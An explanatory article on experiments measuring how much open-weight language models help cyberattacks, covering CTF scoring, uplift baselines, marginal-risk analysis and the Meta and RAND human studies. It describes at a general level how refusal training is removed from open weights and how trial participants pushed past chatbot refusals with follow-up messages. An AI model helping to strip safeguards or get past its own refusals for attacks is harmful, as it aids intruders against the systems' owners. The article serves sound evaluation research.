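# Controlled experiments on open language models assisting cyberattacks

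## What the experiments test and how they are built

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write code, explain security flaws and operate software tools. These abilities could also help someone break into a computer system, write malware (software meant to do harm) or trick a stranger into giving up a password. Since 2023, researchers at AI companies, universities and government institutes have run controlled experiments to measure how much the models help. Much of this work concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. In 2023 these models failed almost every attack test researchers gave them, but by 2026 one had completed a simulated intrusion into a computer network.

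### Open weights and closed access

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps this file on its own servers, and everyone else uses the model through an interface the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and from then on anyone can download, run and modify it. People often call such models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, uses "open-weight" instead because most releases leave out the training data and training code.

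A closed model's developer controls access to the model and can therefore log and filter requests, ban a user who keeps asking for help with break-ins, and repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that developers permanently lose these options when they release a model's weights, because people can share copies and run them on private machines that outsiders can't monitor.

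A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

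The remaining problem, and probably the most important one for these experiments, is that people can alter open-weight models. Developers usually run closed models behind filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers, but someone running an open-weight model privately can leave the filters out. Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, is stored in the weights, but further training can undo it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove refusals, and enough effort will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult. Only one person has to do it, because a safety-stripped model, one altered after release so that it no longer refuses, is as easy to share as the original.

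The size of the largest open models only partly limits their misuse. Tse and colleagues argue that these models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Their argument has some force. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the model, from Z.ai, is a 1.51-terabyte download. But an attacker can rent the hardware. On July 27, 2026, Willison (2026) counted seven companies already selling access to Kimi K3, a still larger model, through a single marketplace. An attacker who rents gives up some secrecy because the hosting company could look at the requests, though it has no obvious reason to look as closely as the developer of a closed model would.

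Eight open-weight releases recur in the experiments. In names such as 405B and 32B, the number counts the parameters in billions.

| Model | Developer | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta (US) | July 2023 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI (France) | April 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Alibaba (China) | November 2024 |
| gpt-oss (20b and 120b) | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 |
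| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 (preview), August 2026 (general release) |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 |

DeepSeek (2026) published a preview of V4-Pro with open weights on April 24, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found the weights of the August version on Hugging Face too. Any experiment on V4-Pro from before August therefore tested the preview. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 (Fortune, 2026), but its *Kimi-K3* (2026) gave July 27 as the date for the weights, so K3 was in effect a closed model for eleven days.

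### The stages of an attack

An intrusion happens in steps, and failing at one usually stops the attacker. The first is reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines the target has and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a flaw, such as an unfixed bug or an unchanged password. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to produce an effect the attacker wants, and it gives a first foothold on one machine. That foothold often has only an ordinary user's rights, so the attacker tries to gain higher privileges, ideally an administrator's, and then spreads through the network to the machine that holds what they want. A phishing message, which tricks an employee into opening a file or typing in a password, can replace the flaw and the exploit. Malware helps the attacker keep control of a machine afterwards.

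Experiments cover this chain unevenly. Most concentrate on finding and exploiting flaws, tasks that fit into a small, self-contained puzzle. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mapped existing tests onto a seven-stage version of the chain devised by the defense company Lockheed Martin. It also drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Exploitation had plenty of tests, but reconnaissance, evasion (staying hidden from defenders) and persistence (keeping access over time) had few, even though the researchers thought models showed real potential in those areas.

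Cyber ranges test the later stages of an attack. They are simulated networks on which a model has to carry out many steps in a row. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. They have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so evasion is largely unmeasured there too.

### A person with a chatbot, or an agent alone

Researchers test this in two basic ways, and one Meta paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), used both. It was published on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which appears in the paper as Llama 3 405B.

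In one study, 62 Meta employees volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security and half with a technical background but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B available as a chatbot. The challenges came from Hack The Box, a commercial practice site. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person finished and how long each phase took. In this design the model only produces text, and a person decides whether to believe it and does the typing.

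The other study had no human participants. Wan and colleagues connected the model to a computer equipped for attacks and aimed it at a Windows machine with known flaws. The model wrote a command, the computer ran it and returned the output, and the model then wrote the next command. They ran the experiment 85 times. A language model working in such a loop is called an agent, and the software that gives it tools, instructions and a memory is called its scaffold.

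Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) formally describe the loop in *Cybench*, a widely used set of hacking tasks from Stanford University. At each step, the agent uses its memory to produce a response containing an action, the environment executes the action and returns an observation, and the scaffold adds both to the memory for the next step. Their agent's memory held only its original instructions and the last three steps. Such a design choice can determine whether a model finishes a long task, even though it is unrelated to how much the model knows about hacking.

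Studying people comes closer to showing whether the model makes an attacker better, which is what most readers want to know. It is also slow and expensive, and people differ so much in skill that small groups give noisy results. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. Its fixed order is another weakness, because the benefit of practice in the first hour could be mistaken for help from the model in the second. Agents are cheap to run repeatedly on identical tasks, and researchers have used them far more, but experiments with agents measure the model and the scaffold together.

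*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a student hacking competition in which teams could steer a model themselves, give the task to an agent, or combine the two. The organizers found that a correct answer did not show whether the team or the model had solved the problem. They therefore required complete logs and gave no credit for a correct answer if the log did not show how it was found.

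### How one exercise gives a score

The "correct answer" in that competition was a flag, a secret string that the organizers of a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) hide where only a successful attack can reach it. Participants solve the exercise by producing the string.

In the Cybench task MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), for example, the solver receives the source files of a small website with a login page, plus the address of a running copy. The files contain a username and password, and a faulty check in the code lets a visitor past the one-time passwords without knowing them. A solver who spots both flaws can log in and read the flag. The solver's files contain only a dummy flag, so the attack has to work against the running copy. An automatic checker compares the submitted string with the real flag and awards 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

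A score of 0 does not show how far the solver got, so Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into smaller questions. MOTP has five, starting with which file holds the password and ending with the flag. In the run shown in their paper, GPT-4o scored 4/5 on these subtasks. It found the flag but missed the question about which file contained the faulty check. The score without this guidance is better for judging danger, because real targets do not come with a list of leading questions.

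The same model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next, so researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so a 10% chance per try becomes about 65% over ten tries. Real gains tend to be smaller. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 high-school-level exercises with one attempt at each and 53 with ten. If its chance had been 47% on every exercise, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them, so evidently it could nearly always solve some and hardly ever solve others. The relevant number of attempts depends on the attack, since someone trying to crack a stolen file on their own computer can easily try ten times, while someone whose first failure trips an alarm may get only one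 try.

The same work shows how much scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. Turtayev and colleagues raised the result to 81 of 85 by giving the model better tools, more turns and a planning step. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 24 of 81 on nearly the same exercises with a different model, Gemini 1.0, and had taken the result as a sign of weak hacking ability. Part of the difference is due to the models, but a low score from a minimal scaffold is still poor evidence that a model cannot do something.

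Flags can also overstate a model's ability, because it may have seen the exercise during training. When Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. They thought seven of those were easy, but could not determine whether the model had seen the exercises before. Benchmark builders try to avoid this problem by using recent competitions, as Cybench does, or unpublished exercises, like the 50 that Rodriguez and colleagues obtained from an outside firm.

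### Agreeing, working and adding

A chatbot may agree to write malicious code that doesn't run, and even code that runs may be no better than what the person could have found in ten minutes with a search engine. Public discussion often treats evidence that a chatbot will help as evidence that it gives an attacker an advantage over a search engine, but testing the two claims requires different experiments.

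To measure agreement, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. The count is informative for a closed model because users can only get the version the developer released. It is of little use for judging what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, because the attacker can use a copy with the safeguards removed. In its 2026 tests, AISI found that safeguards in recent open models were barely an obstacle even when the models were unaltered. To measure ability alone, researchers can use a helpful-only model, the developer's own version without refusal training, as Wan and colleagues did in their phishing test.

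Experimenters have to test a model's help to find out whether it works, by running the malware, submitting the flag, or checking whether the target machine was compromised. In Meta's agent study, the model identified services on the target efficiently and sometimes named the right vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed. A grader who judged only whether the transcripts sounded plausible might have rated the model much higher.

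A model's uplift is the difference in success or speed between people (or agents) who have the model and similar ones who do not. If 50 of 100 novices finish an exercise with a search engine, and 55 of 100 finish it with a search engine and a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is five percentage points. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, which is what the model is compared with. Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift over search engines for either novices or experts, but their study of 62 people may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where the model lets more people carry out an attack, from throughput uplift, where it lets attackers work faster or hit more targets. Success rates can miss throughput uplift, because an expert who would have succeeded anyway may still work much faster or hit many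 more targets with the model.

An open-weight model and a closed model can get the same score on a test but differ considerably in how useful they are to an attacker. Wan and colleagues concluded from their phishing test that the Llama models were unlikely to pose a greater risk than the open and closed models already available to the public. That is reasonable as a statement about ability. But one of the models in the comparison was GPT-4 Turbo, whose developer can refuse requests and close accounts, and nobody can do either for a downloaded copy of Llama.

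## Choosing what the model is compared with

Uplift is measured against a baseline, so researchers who choose different ones for the same model can draw opposite conclusions from the same test. If novices using an open-weight model complete 45% of the exercises, the model may have helped them a lot or not at all, depending on how many the comparison group completes.

### The arithmetic of uplift

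Researchers can express uplift as a difference in percentage points (absolute uplift) or as a ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the baseline success rate (relative uplift). The table uses invented figures, and every row describes the same open model, whose users succeed 45% of the time.

| Baseline | Baseline's success rate | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no help | 5% | 40 points | 9 times |
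| Novices with a search engine | 30% | 15 points | 1.5 times |
| Novices with a closed chatbot | 45% | 0 points | 1 (no change) |

Depending on the comparison chosen, an opponent of releasing this model could truthfully report that it makes novices nine times as successful, and its developer that it makes no difference.

Relative uplift is sensitive to chance when the baseline is low. If the 5% in the first row stands for one success among 20 people, one more novice succeeding by chance would raise it to 10%. Relative uplift would then fall from 9 to 4.5, while absolute uplift would fall only from 40 points to 35. If nothing in the baseline group succeeds, as has happened with vulnerability scanners (programs that check systems for known flaws), relative uplift is undefined.

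Absolute figures are also a better guide to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers express an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Similarly, a model that raises the success rate of a difficult attack from 0.1% to 0.9% achieves the same ninefold improvement as the model in the table, but it adds 8 successes per 1,000 attempts instead of 400. Harm also depends on the number of attempts, which laboratory success rates don't include. If an agent tries 100,000 targets, an increase of 0.8 percentage points means 800 more break-ins.

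### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the debate about baselines draws on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers, some of them at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. It defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves. The paper sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applies them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

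The first step is to name the threat and the people behind it. For vulnerability detection, the attackers range from individual hackers to states. The second is to describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed software large amounts of unusual input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for attacking systems. They also needed only one working flaw, whereas defenders had to deal with all of them.

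Next, the assessor lists existing defenses. Organizations layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, they can run the same vulnerability detection tools on their own systems, and some pay outsiders to report flaws. In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

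The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Other researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The last step is to state the assumptions. Here, they were that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

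Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from open models in vulnerability detection was low at the time. Using the same framework, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent.

The conclusion about vulnerability detection was reasonable in February 2024, but its support was weaker than it may look. The assumption about better models was a forecast, and later experiments cast the most doubt on it. The lack of known cases is also hard to interpret. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up existing work and rarely for novel attacks. The companies can write such reports because they see what happens on their own systems, but nobody has that view of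 private copies of open models, so few cases would come to light even if misuse were common.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to check seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The cyberattack study they checked identified a threat but offered no evidence of marginal risk. They said these studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They warned against treating "cybersecurity risk" as a single risk, since malware and vulnerability detection need separate analyses.

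Laboratory experiments on uplift mostly provide evidence for the fourth step. Even a perfect experiment would leave the fifth step unresolved, and the framework does not settle whether to release a model because it has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk.

### What each baseline can show

Comparing the model's users with people who have no help at all shows the most the model could add for someone with no other resources. It exaggerates uplift for almost everyone else, since attackers have the internet. A more useful baseline removes only AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this baseline for scenarios such as ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay) against a small company. For each scenario, it estimates the risk when attackers make no significant use of AI, then how much that risk grows when all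 of them use it fully. The increase reflects AI as a whole, so a developer can't use it to tell how much one more open-weight release would add.

Meta compared Llama 3 with a search engine, which is a more realistic alternative. This comparison tests whether a model does more than retrieve published information. An MIT study of biological risks left it out. The study reported that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the information was already on the web. In an article for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, the researchers who proposed the marginal-risk framework called the study "a cautionary tale". Two later studies made the comparison, and neither found that language models significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack.

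Comparing the model with a search engine also has problems. A one-hour exercise favors the chatbot because it is faster, while an attacker with a month could find and read the same pages. Search engines have also started showing answers written by language models above their results, so a group with "only a search engine" may be using AI too, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

Comparing a model with existing hacking tools can show whether it does anything that free software doesn't. In 2024, Wan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools and manual techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in programs of realistic size. But comparing scores directly can mislead. As Happe and colleagues explain, a conventional tool has a fixed set of actions, works on targets its operator specifies and needs a skilled operator,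 whereas an agent chooses its own actions and needs much less skill from its user. Most scanners only report flaws, so a scanner running alone may score zero on a test that requires a complete break-in. A skilled person who used the scanner's report to choose published exploit code could do much better. A fair test compares performance with and without the model, using the same tools in both cases.

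A hired expert is the right comparison for an attacker who has money but lacks skills. According to Happe and colleagues, once reasoning models arrived in 2025, prototype agents could match junior penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. But a model that does worse than an expert can be a large help to someone who could never find or afford one, and a comparison with experts would hide that. It would also leave out that an expert may refuse the job or go to the police, and can work on only a limited number of targets at once.

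Comparing a new model with earlier open-weight models shows what it adds to what attackers can already download. This is probably the best baseline for judging a single release, because the developer has no control over either model once it is out. In the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, K3 did far worse than the leading US closed models on offensive tasks but better than the earlier GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *kimi k3 trails frontier us models by a wide margin*. Someone who used the closed models as the baseline would conclude that K3 adds nothing, while someone who used GLM-5.2 would conclude that the release gave attackers something they could not download before.

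The right baseline also depends on the attacker. A state agency already has experts and tools, so comparing a model with an unaided novice shows almost nothing about what the agency would gain. In the master's thesis *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticizes researchers for often leaving the attacker implicit, and proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organization, infrastructure, money and time before testing. This would not end the disagreement about baselines, but it would rule out some comparisons that are irrelevant to that attacker.

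### Is a closed model a fair comparison?

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release adds little risk if the public can already use something equally capable. Wan and colleagues argued this for Llama 3. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI similarly concluded in 2025 that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the weights would not stop them, and everyone else would lose a useful model.

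Whether a closed model offers attackers the same help as an open one depends on its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues argue against assuming that these work. Users sometimes get around them, and some developers let customers retrain closed models, which can weaken refusals. Hacking is especially hard to police because a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. A developer who monitors every request may still not know which ones to block.

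The other side answers that even imperfect control over a closed model limits attackers. The model may refuse a request, and an attacker who relies on it has to keep avoiding detection and can lose the account in the middle of an attack. None of this applies to a downloaded copy with its safeguards removed. In the joint evaluation, K3's safeguards did not block exploit development at all.

Some closed developers make a related argument when they say they may relax their own safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found such provisions, explicit or implied, in the safety policies of six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They point out that the reasoning works for misuse only if attackers know that the other model would help them, can switch to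 it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

These conditions often fail, since attackers may know only the famous models, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone. But the difficulty of switching can also favor the developer of an open-weight model. If someone used to a closed chatbot doesn't want the trouble of renting hardware and setting up a replacement, releasing an equally capable open model would change little for that person.

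The two sides disagree mostly about how well closed models' safeguards work against determined attackers. In the invented figures from earlier, if the closed chatbot's safeguards stop no one, its users succeed 45% of the time and the open model's uplift is zero. If the safeguards stop every attacker, attackers can fall back on a search engine and succeed 30% of the time, so the uplift is 15 points. The truth is somewhere in between. An experiment that scores both models on ability alone, with no refusals or bans, assumes without testing that the safeguards stop no one.

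Developers' own tests of open models do not fill the gap. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that current testing practices are largely built for closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. They proposed four approaches for testing open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

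### Many small steps

Suppose a developer may release any open-weight model that raises novices' success rate by less than five percentage points over the previous model. Again with invented figures, unaided novices succeed 5% of the time and each new model adds four points. Ten successive releases would pass, and novices would then succeed 45% of the time. Each assessment would have been correct, but nobody would have approved the total increase of 40 points.

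The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The problem is worse with open-weight models because a developer cannot withdraw them, so the baseline can only rise. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comparing a new model with those already available can be useful, but making an open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous release is "a slippery slope".

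The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, also objects that a developer can make each step look small by releasing more often, and that several developers can take small steps at once, so that ten companies each adding 1% in a month add 10% between them.

The second sum is too simple, as the post acknowledges in a footnote. Two open models that help with the same attacks do not produce twice as many break-ins as one. One commenter gave an example involving catastrophic accidents, in which a third developer raises the total risk by only 2.88 percentage points because the first two have already brought it to 86.4%. This corrects the arithmetic but does little to justify the baseline, because when several developers offer the same dangerous help, each can correctly say that its own contribution is close to zero, however large the total.

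Comparing a model with its competitors also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Transformer described OpenAI's baseline for gpt-oss as a moving target, and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

One option is to fix the baseline at a date, such as 2023. Anthropic did this for its initial risk assessments, before accounting for safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools and models did not already make possible. The Forum sees two problems with a fixed date. Threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and if only one developer keeps to the old standard, it may fall behind less careful ones.

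Both kinds of baseline are useful. One fixed at a particular date shows how much attackers have gained since then, and a recent one shows how much a single release decision would add. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which they are using. Researchers could easily report both in experiments with agents by rerunning an old model on the same tasks, but experiments with people need another group of participants for each additional baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers still use inconsistent baselines, and total risk could rise without anyone detecting it.

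### What defenders gain

Almost every baseline so far concerns attackers. A typical experiment places a flaw on a test machine and counts how often someone exploits it, and nobody repairs the machine during the attack. In reality, the owner might have used the same model to find the flaw last week. If a model lets attackers find 45 of 100 flaws in a program, but the owner has already used it to find and fix 30 of those 45, attackers are left with 15. These figures are invented too, and the real ones could be much less favorable to defenders, because many organizations take months to install repairs and some never look for flaws.

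Happe and colleagues think the net effect of hacking agents favors attackers in the short term, although in the long run the same technology may give more people access to good defensive testing. Zhang adds that defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools on important systems, whereas attackers can tolerate many failures. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If defenders get early access to a closed model, they have roughly that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar.

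Defenders' gains from an open model should be measured against the same baseline as attackers' gains. A hospital that could use a closed model to check its software gains little from an equally capable open one, unless it can't send its code to an outside company or the closed model refuses to discuss the flaws. Measuring attackers' gains against the closed model but defenders' gains against no AI would make an open release look better than it is, and the reverse would make it look worse.

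## Novices and experts working with a chatbot

Two experiments most directly test whether a chatbot makes someone a better attacker. Meta ran one in 2024 with its open-weight Llama 3 405B, and RAND ran the other between September 2025 and January 2026 with only closed models. Neither found a statistically significant rise in the number of attacks people completed, but both were so small that they could have missed a rise that would worry defenders.

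### Meta's study of Llama 3 405B

Wan and colleagues advertised their study in interest groups for Meta employees. Of the 141 people who volunteered, 97 were eligible because they worked full time in an approved country and were comfortable using a Linux terminal, and 62 completed both hours. The researchers classed 31 of them as experts based on self-reported experience such as professional penetration testing, hacking competitions and certificates. They counted everyone else as a novice, regardless of job. Since even the novices were technical employees who could already use a terminal, real beginners would probably have struggled more.

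In each hour, participants tried to take full control of a Linux machine on Hack The Box. The researchers divided the task into four phases: finding out what services the machine ran, identifying a possible way in, getting in as an ordinary user, and gaining administrator rights. The researchers used two machines and randomly chose which one each person attacked first, so that a difference in difficulty would not look like an effect of the model. Participants had a search engine in the first hour, and in the second they also had Llama 3 405B, without filters, in a chat window. Nobody told participants which model it was or how much to use it.

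Participants timed themselves, but the study lead checked the records of what they had typed and removed any phase they had not actually finished.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with the model | +22% (from 32 to 39) | −6% |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| *p*-value for the difference in completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |
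| Said the model reduced mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

The 31 novices could have completed at most 124 phases in each hour, four per person. They completed 32 without the model and 39 with it, slightly more than one each, and none gained administrator rights in either hour. The time savings come only from phases that people reached in both hours, so they provide little information about the later phases.

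Novices liked the chatbot more than experts did. The drop in mental effort that novices reported was the only survey result that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. But there was almost no correlation (0.04) between the time participants saved and whether they said the model had helped them reach their goals, so a questionnaire would be a bad substitute for the timed exercise. One expert concluded that "the AI is as bad as I am". Another found the model good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at naming a specific exploit to try, which is also where it got stuck when Meta let it attack a machine by itself.

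### What the log-rank test compares

The *p*-values in the table come from a log-rank test, because many people never finished a phase and comparing average times would not have worked. If someone was still stuck when the hour ended, the researchers knew only that the phase would have taken longer than the time available. Medical researchers use the same test to compare survival under two treatments when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. In Meta's study, "surviving" meant not having finished a phase yet, and the clock for each phase started when the person finished the previous one.

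The test looks at each moment when someone finishes a phase and counts how many people were still working on it in each condition. Say 20 people were still working with the model and 30 without. If the model makes no difference, each of the 50 is equally likely to finish next, so the expected number of finishers with the model is 20/50, or 0.4. Adding up these expectations over every completion gives *E*, the number of completions the model's users should have if the model does nothing. The test compares *E* with the number they actually had, *O*:

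*Z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*V*

*V* is the variance, a measure of how far *O* would differ from *E* by chance. In the example above, that one moment would add 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to *V*. People who run out of time stay in the count until the hour ends, so the test uses the fact that they had not finished by then. A *Z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a *p*-value under 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

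The novices' *p*-value of 0.34 means that if the model had no effect, about one study in three would still find a difference at least as large as the one observed. For the experts' difference, the figure is about three in four. Neither figure is the probability that the model has no effect.

The test was also rather insensitive. By a standard approximation, a log-rank test based on the novices' 71 completions (32 and 39) has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model almost doubles the rate at which people finish phases. The same 31 people worked in both hours, but the approximation and a standard log-rank test both treat the hours as the work of different people. Someone quick in the first hour was probably quick in the second, so comparing each person's two hours might have revealed a smaller effect.

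### The fixed order and other flaws

The worst flaw is that people always used the model in the second hour, so the benefit of an hour's practice could be mistaken for help from the model. The break between the hours lasted only five to ten minutes, so people started the second already warmed up. The researchers randomized the order of the machines, but this doesn't solve the problem because the model still always came second.

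Letting half the participants use the model in the first hour would have balanced out the effect of practice, but it would have created a smaller problem, because people who learned a technique from the chatbot would carry it into the hour without one. Two separate groups would avoid both problems but require more people, because nobody serves as their own comparison. Wan and colleagues were already short of proctors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts.

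Other flaws could have made the model look worse. Sessions sometimes ran late, so people may have rushed the second hour to get to a meeting. One participant said that waiting for the model's long answers slowed them down, but that they had been reluctant to interrupt because they thought the observers would want the complete text. An outage also forced seven experts to do their second hour on another day. The machines were among the easiest on the site, and an hour is short, so the results would not show whether the model is more useful on harder or longer tasks.

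These flaws bias the results in both directions, so the size of the model's real effect is unknown. In the body of the paper, the researchers call the uplift for both groups "negligible". The data better support their more careful conclusion in the appendix, that they can't tell whether the changes came from the model, chance or the study's design.

### RAND's randomized trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger trial, which avoided the order problem by using separate groups. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed. Participants worked on three attack chains, which are sequences of questions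 that follow an attack from start to finish. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND wanted to study attackers below expert level, so it compared novices with people who had more technical skill.

The effects of AI on completing a whole chain were mostly too small to be statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

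AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. In their view, AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but did not make them better at every later step. Meta's data may show a similar pattern. The widest gap between novices with and without the model appeared in the second phase, when participants looked for a possible way in, although that gap was not significant either. Help late in a chain might also go unnoticed, because everyone attempts the first question but only a small and unusually able group reaches the last ones.

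Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't statistically significant, and they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, those people were probably slow, and including them would make the measured speedup smaller than any one person's speedup. With few finishers, the differences could just as easily be due to chance.

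Half of the participants with AI ran into at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages to get past one. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made people less efficient, so safeguards reduced the uplift the models could have given.

### How large an effect the trials could miss

"No significant uplift" may mean that the model did nothing or that the trial was too small to tell. A power calculation shows how large a real difference has to be before a trial is likely to detect it. For two groups of *n* people with a success rate near *p*, the smallest difference a trial can reliably detect is approximately

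*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The smallest difference a trial can reliably detect, *d*, depends on the number of people in each group. RAND's trial had 157 people, or about 78 per group. If about half of them succeed at a task, *d* = 2.8 × √(0.5/78), or 22 percentage points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the trial an 80% chance of catching a real difference of that size. If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Catching that effect 80% of the time would take nearly 400 people in each group, about five times RAND's number.

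RAND's most interesting figure, the 18-point difference, covers only novices, and an estimate from a subgroup is less precise. If half of each group were novices, there would be 39 with AI and 39 without, and the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 32 points. The measured difference of 18 points would have a margin of error of roughly 22 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 4 points to an increase of about 40. The subgroup sizes are assumed, but no plausible split would make the margin small.

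Almost nobody finished the harder chains, so the trial could miss a meaningful effect of AI on them. If nobody without AI had completed one, at least six of the 78 people with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If five had finished, 6% of the amateurs with AI would have carried out an attack that nobody without it completed, and the difference would still not be significant.

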